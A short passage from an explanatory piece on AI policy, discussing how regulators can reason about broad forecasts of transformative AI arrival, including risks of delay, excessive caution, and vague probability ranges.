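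Officials could use a range covering most of a century as an excuse to leave the problem to their successors, since nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, but a forecast that broad usually includes a substantial chance of early arrival. Ord's very broad forecast, for example, gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years. In the invented example, a 7% chance of the fast case was enough to justify preparing.

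A wide range of forecasts can also be misused to argue for too much caution. Sarma and colleagues point out that if the possible harm is large enough, a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution. The regulator's table guards against this by including the costs of acting too early. By those figures, a 10% chance justifies hiring evaluators but not imposing full rules.

Some broad forecasts are also just vague. An official who says that AGI could arrive at any time between 2027 and 2100 hasn't said whether the chance by 2030 is 2% or 40%. Given the costs in the table, it makes sense to wait if the chance is 2% and to prepare if it is 40%.
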